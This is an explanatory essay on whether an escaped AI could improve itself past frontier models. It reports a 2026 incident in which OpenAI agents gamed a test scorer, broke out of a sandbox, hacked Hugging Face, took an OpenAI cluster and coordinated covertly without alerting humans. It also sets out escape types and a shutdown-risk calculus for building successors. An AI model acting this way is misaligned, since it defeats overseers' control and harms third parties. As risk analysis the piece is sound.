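# Could an escaped AI improve itself past the best human-built models, and how fast?

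## What has to be estimated, and for which kind of escape

An escaped AI system is one that acts outside its developer's control, either on outside machines or unnoticed on the developer's own. It might try to make itself more capable, and if each improvement made it better at finding the next one, its progress could accelerate. Researchers have discussed this possibility since the 1950s. It became a practical concern in 2026, when several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into computers without permission.

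An estimate has to cover both how fast the escaped system could improve and how fast the frontier advances. The frontier is the most capable models that companies have built at a given time, including unreleased ones. Companies go on building new models with far more hardware, so a system that improves quickly can still fall further behind them. Overtaking happens when the escaped system, or a successor it built, becomes more capable than the frontier. A successor here means a new or retrained model that a system builds to carry on its aims.

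### Weights, training and the machinery around them

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run copies of the model and alter them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, about what an ordinary portable drive holds.

Training produces or changes the weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer sets the weights to random numbers, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, and adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, over trillions of fragments. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that alters an existing model. For instance, fine-tuning on a few thousand solved programming exercises can make a model better at programming. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, and doesn't change the weights.

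Training a model takes far more computation than running it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text, and running the model takes about two. For a model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, training on 20 trillion fragments of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Writing an answer of a thousand fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, so the training run takes as much computation as 60 billion answers. An escaped system might therefore be able to run copies of itself long before it could pretrain a successor from scratch.

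The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model in a plain chat window can only reply. If the harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, the model can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. People call a model in such a harness an agent. A better harness can help the agent achieve more without any change to the model's weights.

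Computing power is the hardware capacity available for running models, experiments and training. A hundred chips provide 2,400 chip-hours a day, and any chip-hour used to test a new training method can't be used to run copies of the model. Software efficiency is how much capability a system gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If better code lets the same hundred chips run 2,000 copies of a model instead of 1,000, software efficiency has doubled. An escaped system that cannot get more chips can still get more work out of the ones it has, so much of the later argument is about software.

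### Good's argument and what it leaves open

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser traces the idea to a 1959 text by Good and finds a related warning in Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

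Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). By definition, an escaped system does not meet that condition.

The argument gives little basis for an estimate. It starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, and a system could escape well before reaching that level. It establishes that the machine could design something better, but leaves open whether it could get the chips, run the experiments and wait out the training. It also leaves open how much better each new version would be. Suppose the first new version improves on the original by 10 per cent, the next improves on that one by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but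 no version would be even 22 per cent better than the original.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI helps build a better AI, which then does the same work better. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly. Humans may still do almost all the work, or AI may do all of it. The system may alter its own files or build an entirely new system. Progress may explode, speed up by some multiple, or get a boost that quickly fizzles out. By this definition, the loop has been running on a small scale for years. One of Ord's examples is from 2022, when an AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of AI models.

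Other definitions of self-improvement are much stricter. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, describes a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself. Schlak reported in July 2026 that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, although AI had sped up bits of training code. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded a company to build such systems, told Schlak the chance of one was about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Most of the gap between that forecast and claims that self-improvement is already under way comes from the definition. Ord's definition is more useful for estimating, because the estimator has to state how much of the work the AI does and how large each gain is.

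It also helps to specify which self-improvement loop is meant, because the claim that an escaped AI "could improve itself" might refer to an afternoon's work on its harness or to an industrial project. Ord lists several loops: AI could help to make faster chips, design better chips for existing factories, make pretraining cheaper or more effective, fine-tune its own weights, or modify its harness. Some of these are easier for an escaped system to use than others. A harness is ordinary code, which an agent can rewrite and test on modest hardware. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and machines fit for training. Pretraining a successor takes vastly more hardware, and making new chips takes a factory and all its suppliers. The loops also differ in what Ord calls generation time, the time one cycle takes, which could be months or years for many of them.

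### Four events that go by the name of escape

News reports have used "escape" and "rogue AI" for different kinds of events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four. A system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers. It breaks out when it gets beyond the sandbox, the closed test environment in which its developer runs it. In a full escape, the weights leave the developer and copies run on hardware that the developer does not control. In insider infiltration, the system stays on the developer's own machines and works against the developer's intentions.

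On 9 October 2026, Sourbut classed breaking in and breaking out as having already happened, and full escape and insider infiltration as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The best-documented case of the first two is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* lists other incidents: three that Anthropic disclosed, one from Meta, and an attack on a real target by an Anthropic model during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Willison (2026) adds Google's Gemini, which hacked three companies.

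In an ordinary breakout, the agent's commands reach outside computers while the model keeps running on the developer's chips, so the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. This differs from the escape readers easily picture, in which a program copies itself onto the internet. Some specialists object to the word "escape" even for an ordinary breakout. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert argues that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls and underestimated the model, so the incident is not evidence that an AI independently chose to escape. The expert still took the model's skill seriously. The objection is about motive, which an estimate has to treat separately from ability.

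The conclusion that infiltration had not yet happened is less certain than the one about full escape. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face had by then been abusing OpenAI's internal test systems for weeks, and had set up a shared message board there that the company's researchers did not know about. This is partway to infiltration, though OpenAI had launched these agents itself, on tasks it had set. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, still places full infiltration in the future. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) predicts that frontier agents will likely be able to set up a covert, persistent deployment inside an AI company within six months of late August, or by about February 2027. A successful infiltration would also go unnoticed,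 so the lack of a report is weaker evidence against it than against stolen weights turning up on someone else's servers.

### Outside hardware or the developer's own

A breakout that ends when the run ends gives a system little time for research on itself, so a sustained effort needs copies that keep running. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024) introduced the term rogue deployment for a model that runs without its developer's safety measures. It distinguished internal deployments, in the developer's data centre, from external ones, on hardware the developer does not control. Copies can run in either setting, and each needs its own estimate because nearly every input differs.

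Computing power is the obvious difference. Copies on outside hardware have whatever they can obtain and keep. For a rogue deployment on the developer's own hardware, Redwood Research gives a range from the leftovers of a job budgeted at 100 chip-hours (one eight-chip server for half a day) to most of a data centre. Knowing that a deployment is internal is therefore not enough to estimate its computing power. The risk of being shut down also differs, because a developer knows where its own data centre is and can switch it all off, at great expense, whereas copies elsewhere have to be found first.

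The starting point also depends on the kind of escape. Copies on outside hardware have the weights as they stood on the day they left, and they have to make up for the developer's later discoveries through their own work. A rogue deployment inside the company is already where the code, the experimental results and the next model are kept. Cotra describes how agents there could draw later, more capable models into their group as the company finishes them. Overtaking then loses much of its meaning, because a group that includes the company's newest model is at the frontier without having improved itself. The question becomes whether the company still controls its own frontier. A single probability for "an escaped AI" doesn't describe either case, because it averages the chance of overtaking the companies from outside with the chance of taking control inside one of them.

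### More capable at what

There is no agreed measure of intelligence. Ord notes that AI researchers work around this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the share a system solves, but someone still has to decide how much each skill counts. Some reject this approach altogether. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which a list of mastered skills does not capture.

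The choice of measure can reverse the answer. Suppose an escaped system solves 62 per cent of a set of hard research problems and the best company model solves 60, but the escaped system runs 1,000 copies and the company runs a million. The escaped system is ahead if we compare the best single models, but far behind if we compare total research output. The gap in output is perhaps somewhat less than a factor of a thousand, because a million copies duplicate one another's work more than a thousand do. The escaped system might also have pulled ahead much earlier on one skill, such as hacking, by putting all its training into that skill while the company spread its effort over everything its customers want.

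People who defend computer networks should care most about the single skill. Total research output is a better guide to who will be ahead next year, because it drives the next round of improvement, and a narrow lead in the best model could vanish within weeks. The best single model matters when having more models cannot make up for lower ability, for instance if a company's models can stop the escaped system only by understanding what it is doing.

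Judging whether one system has overtaken another requires only a ranking, but measuring how fast a system is improving requires a scale, and the choice of scale can make the same history look steady or explosive. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. Saying that an AI's capability will grow "exponentially" therefore means little without naming the quantity being measured.

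The estimate depends on six questions, taken in order. Would the system try to improve its own capabilities? How much computing power could it get and keep? How fast could its capability grow on that hardware if research required only thinking? How much would experiments, training runs and the need for human judgement slow it down? How far would the best human-built models advance in the meantime? Would the system overtake them, and when? Each answer is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose an estimator gives a 50 per cent chance that the system tries to improve itself, a 20 per cent chance that it gets and keeps enough computing power if it tries, and a 10 per cent chance that it overtakes the best human-built models given both. The overall probability of overtaking is then 1 per cent. The 10 per cent figure depends heavily on how much computing power counted as "enough", so an estimator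 who changes that amount tenfold has to estimate the figure again.

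## Deciding whether the system would want to improve itself

Companies improve their models because they sell them. An escaped system has no employer asking for a better version, so forecasters need another reason to expect it to improve itself. For forecasting purposes, a system "wants" something if it reliably picks actions that bring that thing about, regardless of what happens inside it.

The usual argument is that a system might want to improve itself because doing so could help it achieve many other goals. Self-improvement would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. It would not also have to be a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake.

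### The argument from useful means

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008, contains an early argument that AI systems would want to improve themselves. He asked his audience to imagine a robot that only wants to play chess. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concluded that such systems would have a strong motive to improve themselves and would treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

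The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better by making yourself smarter.

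Written out for an escaped system, the argument has four premises:

1. More capability would help the system achieve most of the goals it might have.
2. The system recognises this.
3. It is able to make itself more capable.
4. The gain outweighs the costs.

If all four hold, the system will probably try.

Capability helps with most goals, but there are exceptions. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence, and an escaped system that can consult a company's newest model is in roughly that position. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spends improving itself delays the milk. The motive for self-improvement is strongest in what Bostrom calls a special case, where the agent's goals have almost no upper limit and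 it could become the first superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. An escaped system well behind the companies may not be able to do that, so its motive depends partly on whether it thinks it could overtake them.

A system doesn't need to be very advanced to recognise that improving itself could be useful. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reported that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could readily explain the standard arguments about AI risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Internet text used to train models contains many arguments for self-improvement. It also contains arguments against it, so a system that recognises the benefit will probably recognise the dangers too. Reciting an argument is also easier than acting on it during a task.

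It is cleaner to ask at this stage whether the system would try to improve itself if it had the means, and to leave the means for later. The means depend on the kind of escape. After an ordinary breakout, for instance, the system may be able to rewrite its harness but not its weights. An estimator who considers motive and means together can easily count the same obstacle twice, by lowering the estimate of motive because the system may lack chips and then lowering the estimate of its computing power for the same reason.

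The argument that a system would want to improve itself is weakest when it comes to the drawbacks. One is that research takes chips away from the system's other work. Suppose a system uses half its chips for three months on research that doubles its software efficiency. It loses one and a half months' worth of work, then gains an extra month's worth every month, so it makes up the lost work four and a half months after it started. A system that expects to finish its work or lose its machines before then would do better to skip the research. Self-improvement may also attract attention. The most serious drawback is that the improved version might no longer have the same goals, and most of the debate over motive is about this risk.

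### From useful to likely

Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it achieve its goals. Several philosophers have examined that inference, including Christian Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), David Thorstad in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and Gallow. Thorstad points out that agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A developer may likewise have trained a model to care about honesty or about staying within its instructions, and the model may still care about these after it escapes.

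How much this matters depends on how the system escaped. A system that left on its own initiative has already disregarded at least one instruction, but one whose weights were stolen may still have all its scruples. Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Self-improvement can be much more modest. A system could rewrite its own harness without harming anyone, so it would have fewer scruples about doing so.

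Gallow's doubt is more technical. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us, and assigns each possible outcome *W* a random desirability *D*(*W*). The agent picks the action *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*), where *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *A*. If two actions have different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. So if its only options are to improve itself or carry on as before, there is a 50% chance that it will choose to improve itself.

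When an agent has three or more options, an action with predictable results is more likely to be the best one than an action with unpredictable results. The desirability of an action that could lead to many outcomes is an average of the outcomes' desirabilities. Averages tend to lie near the middle, while the best of several options tends to be an extreme. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others could each lead to any of four equally likely results, all different. If the desirabilities follow a bell curve, the certain action comes out best about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30. This bias works against self-improvement, since an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. Gallow also found biases towards keeping one's desires and towards actions that allow more choices later, but none towards cognitive enhancement.

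Gallow assumes random desires to test Bostrom's claim on its own terms, but they are a poor model of a trained system. He grants that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Companies train their models to complete difficult tasks, and more capability usually helps with those. The bias towards later choices may also favour self-improvement, since the reason for getting better is to have more options afterwards. Alexander Turner and colleagues came closer to Bostrom's view in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries the best strategy for most goals tends to lead towards more of it. The proof covers only perfect strategies, and they left extending it to the imperfect strategies of real systems for future work.

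Self-improvement would be useful for many goals, which gives some reason to expect it but no particular probability. Any knowledge of the system's actual goals should count for more than this general argument.

### The successor problem

Salib accepts that more capability is useful but argues that a system would still avoid improving itself. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they can't be sure it will share their goals. An AI considering building a more capable AI would face the same problem.

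Suppose a system trained to make paper clips builds a more capable successor. If it gives the successor a different job, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for the same resources and the successor will probably win. Giving the successor the same objective may not help, because training normally rewards a system for what that system does. The successor would want to make as many paper clips as possible itself, and the original would be a rival.

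The original could try to avoid the rivalry by retraining itself, or by giving both systems the same objective. Salib thinks neither would work because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the rewarded one during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key, although half were now useless. Similarly, the paper-clip system might have come to care about bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see this as a disaster because it cares about bending. The original couldn't simply copy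 this goal into its successor, because what it has learned is spread across billions of weights that it can't fully interpret.

Changing its own weights carries the same danger. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that a system whose goals had shifted would not want to change back, since it would want to protect its new goals.

Advocates of the argument from useful means had seen part of this. Omohundro said in 2008 that systems would deliberate carefully before modifying themselves, because a subtle change to their goals could make them behave very badly, by their present standards, for their entire future. Bostrom considers keeping one's final goals in a sense even more fundamental than survival, and it is the item on his list that Gallow's analysis supports best. There is some evidence of this tendency in practice. *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* (Salib, 2025) describes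 tests from late 2024 in which models acted to stop their developers from changing their goals.

The timing also matters, because a system that can improve itself before it understands the danger will start at once. Salib expects the understanding to come first. The risk is easy to grasp, even from films about hostile machines, but few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its maker intends. If AIs find these things hard in the same order, a system able to improve itself will already know the risk but won't yet know how to remove it. Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it. Companies decide whether to build the next model, so the continued progress of their models doesn't refute him. An escaped system that made this decision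 itself would be a better test of his prediction.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would follow automatically, but a weaker reason to expect restraint. Humans have the same grounds for hesitation, and the heads of leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, yet their companies keep building more capable models. Salib attributes this to an arms race in which nobody stops because the others won't. He thinks AIs could coordinate better, for example by showing one another their code, and that only a few would be able to improve themselves at first. But an agreement among escaped systems would not stop the companies. Salib suggests that AIs might then try to slow human research, which would narrow the gap to the frontier without any self-improvement.

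The chance that at least one escaped system tries to improve itself rises with the number of unrelated systems that escape. If ten such systems each have a 20 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. Ten copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so they don't count as ten unrelated systems.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, or choosing means to one's goals, doesn't require an agent to keep those goals. If they are right, a system could reason well without caring whether its successor shared its goals, and Salib's objection would apply only to systems that do care.

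### Improvements that leave the goals alone

The successor problem does not apply equally to every improvement. Some leave the weights unchanged, so a system could make them with little risk of changing its goals. The table ranks the main kinds of improvement from least to most risky for those goals. The order is a judgement, and a particular change can be riskier than its rank suggests.

| Improvement | What changes | Risk to the system's goals |
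|---|---|---|
| Faster inference | Speed and cost | Very low if the outputs stay the same |
| More copies | Number of workers | Low, though copies may compete or behave differently as a group |
| Better harness | Tools, memory and instructions | Low to moderate, since new instructions or memories can redirect the system |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow skill | Weights, usually slightly | Moderate, with the original available for comparison |
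| Long further training by trial and error | Weights, perhaps a great deal | High, since new strategies may bring new goals |
| Successor pretrained from scratch | Everything | Highest, since the successor inherits nothing automatically |

Salib finds some risk in both copying and faster hardware. If each copy wants credit for its own work, the copies will compete with one another. Even copies with identical goals might, as a group, do things that none of them intended, as companies and governments do. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would face different trade-offs from the person it came from, and might come to want different things. These concerns are real, but much smaller than the worry about a newly trained mind.

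The improvements that are less likely to change an escaped system's goals are also among those that need the least hardware, so the risk of changing them would do little to discourage the system from the self-improvements it could make most easily.

That fear could still limit how far the system gets. Running more copies and speeding up inference may do little to make its best single model more capable. If overtaking human-built models requires a better single model, the system will probably have to change its weights at some point, and it will then face the successor problem again.

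By then it might have found a way to pass on its goals. Unlike human developers, the system can copy itself into a test, give the copy and a candidate successor the same ten thousand decisions, and compare the answers. It can also improve in small steps and check each one. But agreement in tests doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. The AI that collected keys would have looked sensible in every training level. Small risks also add up over many steps. If each new version has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the previous version's goals, the original goals have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten versions.

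### When a risky successor is worth building

A simple calculation shows when a system would take the risk. Let *s*0 be its chance of achieving its goals without a successor, *s*1 the chance if it builds a successor that shares those goals, and *q* the probability that the successor does share them. Assume for now that a successor with other goals is worth nothing to it. Building one gives a chance of success of *q* × *s*1, so it pays when

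*q* × *s*1 > *s*0, or equivalently *q* > *s*0 / *s*1.

Suppose a system in a weak position has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding on its own and a 20 per cent chance with a successor that shares its goals. It should build the successor if *q*, the chance that the successor shares its goals, is above 10 per cent, even if the successor will probably have different goals. A system in a strong position, with a 50 per cent chance on its own and a 90 per cent chance with a successor that shares its goals, should build one only if *q* is above 56 per cent.

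The comfortable system may still make safer improvements. If it puts *q* at 50 per cent, it would have only a 45 per cent chance of success with the successor, so it should decline. Running more copies might raise its own chance from 50 to 55 per cent, with a 99 per cent probability that the copies keep working for the same goals. Its overall chance of success would then be just over 54 per cent, which is better than doing nothing.

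The threat of shutdown can make a system more willing to gamble on a successor. Suppose the system with a 50 per cent chance of success learns that its developer has an 80 per cent chance of finding and stopping it before it finishes. Its chance of success drops to 10 per cent. If a more capable successor would face only a 50 per cent chance of being stopped, the successor's chance of success drops from 90 to 45 per cent. The gamble is now worthwhile if *q* exceeds 22 per cent, down from 56. Searching for an escaped system therefore gives it a reason to gamble, though the search may well be worth it anyway.

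Newer company models have a similar effect. An escaped system that chooses not to improve itself avoids creating a more capable rival, but the companies will create one anyway, with goals the system had no part in choosing. This is a serious problem for Salib's predicted plateau. Humanity could in principle avoid the danger by stopping AI development everywhere, but a single escaped system usually can't, so its chance of success without a successor shrinks as company models improve.

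Whether a system in a weak position gambles on a successor depends heavily on how bad it thinks a successor with other goals would be. The simple rule assumes that such a successor is worth nothing. Let *v* be its value to the original, on a scale where success counts as 1 and ordinary failure as 0. The successor is then worth building when *q* exceeds (*s*0 − *v*) / (*s*1 − *v*). If the original survives and keeps half of its 2 per cent chance, *v* is 0.01 and the threshold drops from 10 to about 5 per cent. If the successor would actively work against what the original cares about, so that *v* is −0.2, the threshold rises to 55 per cent, and the system in the weak position needs almost as much confidence as the one in the strong position did.

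In these formulas, *q* is the system's own estimate of the chance that its goals will survive in a successor. An overconfident system will go ahead with improving itself even if the estimator is convinced that goals are hard to pass on. A successor that abandons those goals can still overtake the companies' best models. The actual chance that the goals survive matters for what happens after that.

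### Improving itself to finish a task

Everything so far assumes a system with lasting goals, but a system without them might also improve itself to finish a task sooner, or to be able to finish it at all. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case, which Turner and colleagues recount in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. An agent given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

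In an August 2026 blog post about the attack on Hugging Face, researchers at Redwood Research write that they think the agents were probably seeking a high score on the test they were taking, with no long-term agenda. They warn that the same kind of misalignment "will launch recursive self-improvement", meaning that companies will put models with such motives to work on building better AI. This doesn't show that an escaped system would take up that work unasked, but the same motive could lead it to. A more capable system gets a higher score, and one that has already ignored its limits may also be willing to change its own harness or weights.

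Current training already creates some pressure toward self-improvement. The podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that developers usually give models a limited amount of computing power for a task and train them hard to complete it. He considers this the main reason a model might have started a rogue deployment in mid-2026, since extra resources would make it more likely to finish the task. Taking more computing power would become self-improvement if the model used it to run more copies of itself.

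Salib's objection about successors is weakest for systems with the least ambitious motives. A system that cares only about its current task has no long-term goals to protect, so it can accept a successor with quite different goals, as long as that successor finishes the task.

Those systems also have less reason to improve themselves much, and that reason would normally end with the task. An agent with a week to complete its task gains nothing from research that takes four and a half months to yield a net benefit. It might rewrite its harness or write itself a better tool, but it wouldn't pretrain a successor.

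How much self-improvement a task leads to depends on whether using time and resources counts against the agent, and on whether anything ends the run once the job is done. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. It could make them and then keep checking the count indefinitely, gathering more resources for each round of checks, as long as it has nothing better to do. Gallow's milk-fetching agent would not keep going like this, because every delay counts against it. Open-ended assignments such as "earn as much money as possible" are riskier than ones with a clear finish. If the assignment is AI research, the system could pursue self-improvement without first seeing it as a means to another goal.

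The evidence for this route is weaker than the argument for it. A reader of the Redwood Research post objected that score-seeking is an explanation inferred from behaviour, and that the attack took place during a hacking test in which OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off some of its usual safeguards. The reader called the path from there to an intelligence explosion and takeover a coherent threat model, but said one incident does not establish it. This objection seems right. The attack makes it more plausible that a system would take forbidden steps to finish a job, but it doesn't show how often those steps would include research on itself.

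An estimator can allow for both routes by calculating the chance of each kind of improvement separately. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the escaped system has lasting goals and a 70 per cent chance that it only wants to finish a task. If it has lasting goals, there is a 90 per cent chance that it improves its harness and a 40 per cent chance that it tries to build a successor. If it only has a task, those chances are 50 and 5 per cent. The overall chance is then 62 per cent for the harness and about 16 per cent for the successor, which shows how the same system can be likely to improve its harness but unlikely to try to build a successor.

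## What uncontrolled systems have pursued so far

The best evidence on what AI systems do outside their developer's control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The agents worked together for days on projects no human had assigned, and most of their written reasoning survives, so investigators could check what they were trying to get. They were mostly trying to get a high score on a test. They also collected tools, access and shared knowledge, which is more directly relevant to self-improvement than the attack is.

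### The incident and its investigation

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a specified weakness and had to use it to retrieve hidden data. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't give access to the data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but some found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet through flaws in internal software, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

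According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated during three visits to OpenAI, totaling six days. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This was too much to read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and the investigators spot-checked it.

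The investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts weakens the findings somewhat, because the model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the outlook of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The investigators also lacked data at first, because the roughly 285 transcripts available on their first two visits covered only about 30 per cent of the activity on the message board. Cotra recalls in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that they couldn't yet tell whether the agents' talk of orders and vetoes was real coordination or a kind of play-acting. On the third visit they received transcripts covering over 90 per cent of the activity, and could follow projects from one agent to the next.

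### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had read the test's published paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had never set up that check, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that this work did not raise the agents' scores.

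The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. METR's analysis agents labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Stated reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
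| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and the two main reasons are hard to tell apart, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. The overall pattern matches the transcripts they quote.

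The middle rows of the table matter most for the argument from useful means. Many agents sought access and information before they had a specific use for them. Cotra describes them working hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental behaviour, though the agents were acquiring resources and not making themselves more intelligent.

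The agents also took risks for one another. Some experiments on the scorer could ruin the run of the agent performing them but give the others useful information. Many of the agents that volunteered had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and expected to fail anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which still expected to pass, pulled out of a similar experiment because the risk to its own task seemed greater than the benefit. This difference fits the earlier calculation about risky successors, in which a system with little to lose is more willing to gamble. The volunteering also counts against Salib's worry that copies would compete for credit, at least for copies trained with rewards for teamwork.

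Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board before the attack joined in. Many recognised that it was outside their task, and a few refused. One agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a human, and none did so. Thorstad's point that agents have other goals besides the main one holds here, but in most cases the agents put the main goal first.

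### Weights, computing power, time and successors

An agent trying to improve itself might look for its own weights, more chips, a longer run or a way to train a new model. METR describes no agent seeking any of these in order to become more capable, but none of the investigators' twelve searches across all the transcripts was for attempts to obtain weights or computing power, or to train a successor. The searches were for behaviour such as helping peers, deceiving humans and tampering with records. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and everything after 13 July.

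On weights, METR reports nothing either way.

There is more evidence about computing power. Each agent had a fixed budget, and OpenAI describes how the message board let agents pool the computing power of separate runs. Agents with large budgets took on long projects, and for the risky experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left. This made better use of the group's existing computing power but didn't add to it. The agents did take over an outside machine rented by another company's customer, but METR describes them using it for internet access and as a base for the attack, not to run more copies of a model.

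Cotra's explanation is that the agents had no permission to launch others. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if one of them had found an easy way to do it, the method would probably have appeared on the message board and the group would have started a rogue deployment. The July record doesn't test that prediction. The agents had a better opportunity on 19 July, when they gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. The company's security monitoring raised an alert the same day. OpenAI shut down six small computing environments that the agents had created there, and it doesn't describe any of them as running copies of a model.

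The evidence on running time suggests that these agents were not trying to preserve themselves. Some deliberately ended their runs early to help the group. One asked for a two-hour delay to continue its own task, then apparently agreed to end its run. Others tried to trigger restarts of their environments to get a fresh copy of the program they had to attack, or a record without the answer they had obtained by cheating. A restart would also have wiped some of the agent's recent memory. These agents treated running time as a means of getting a score, and gave it up when they thought the score was lost.

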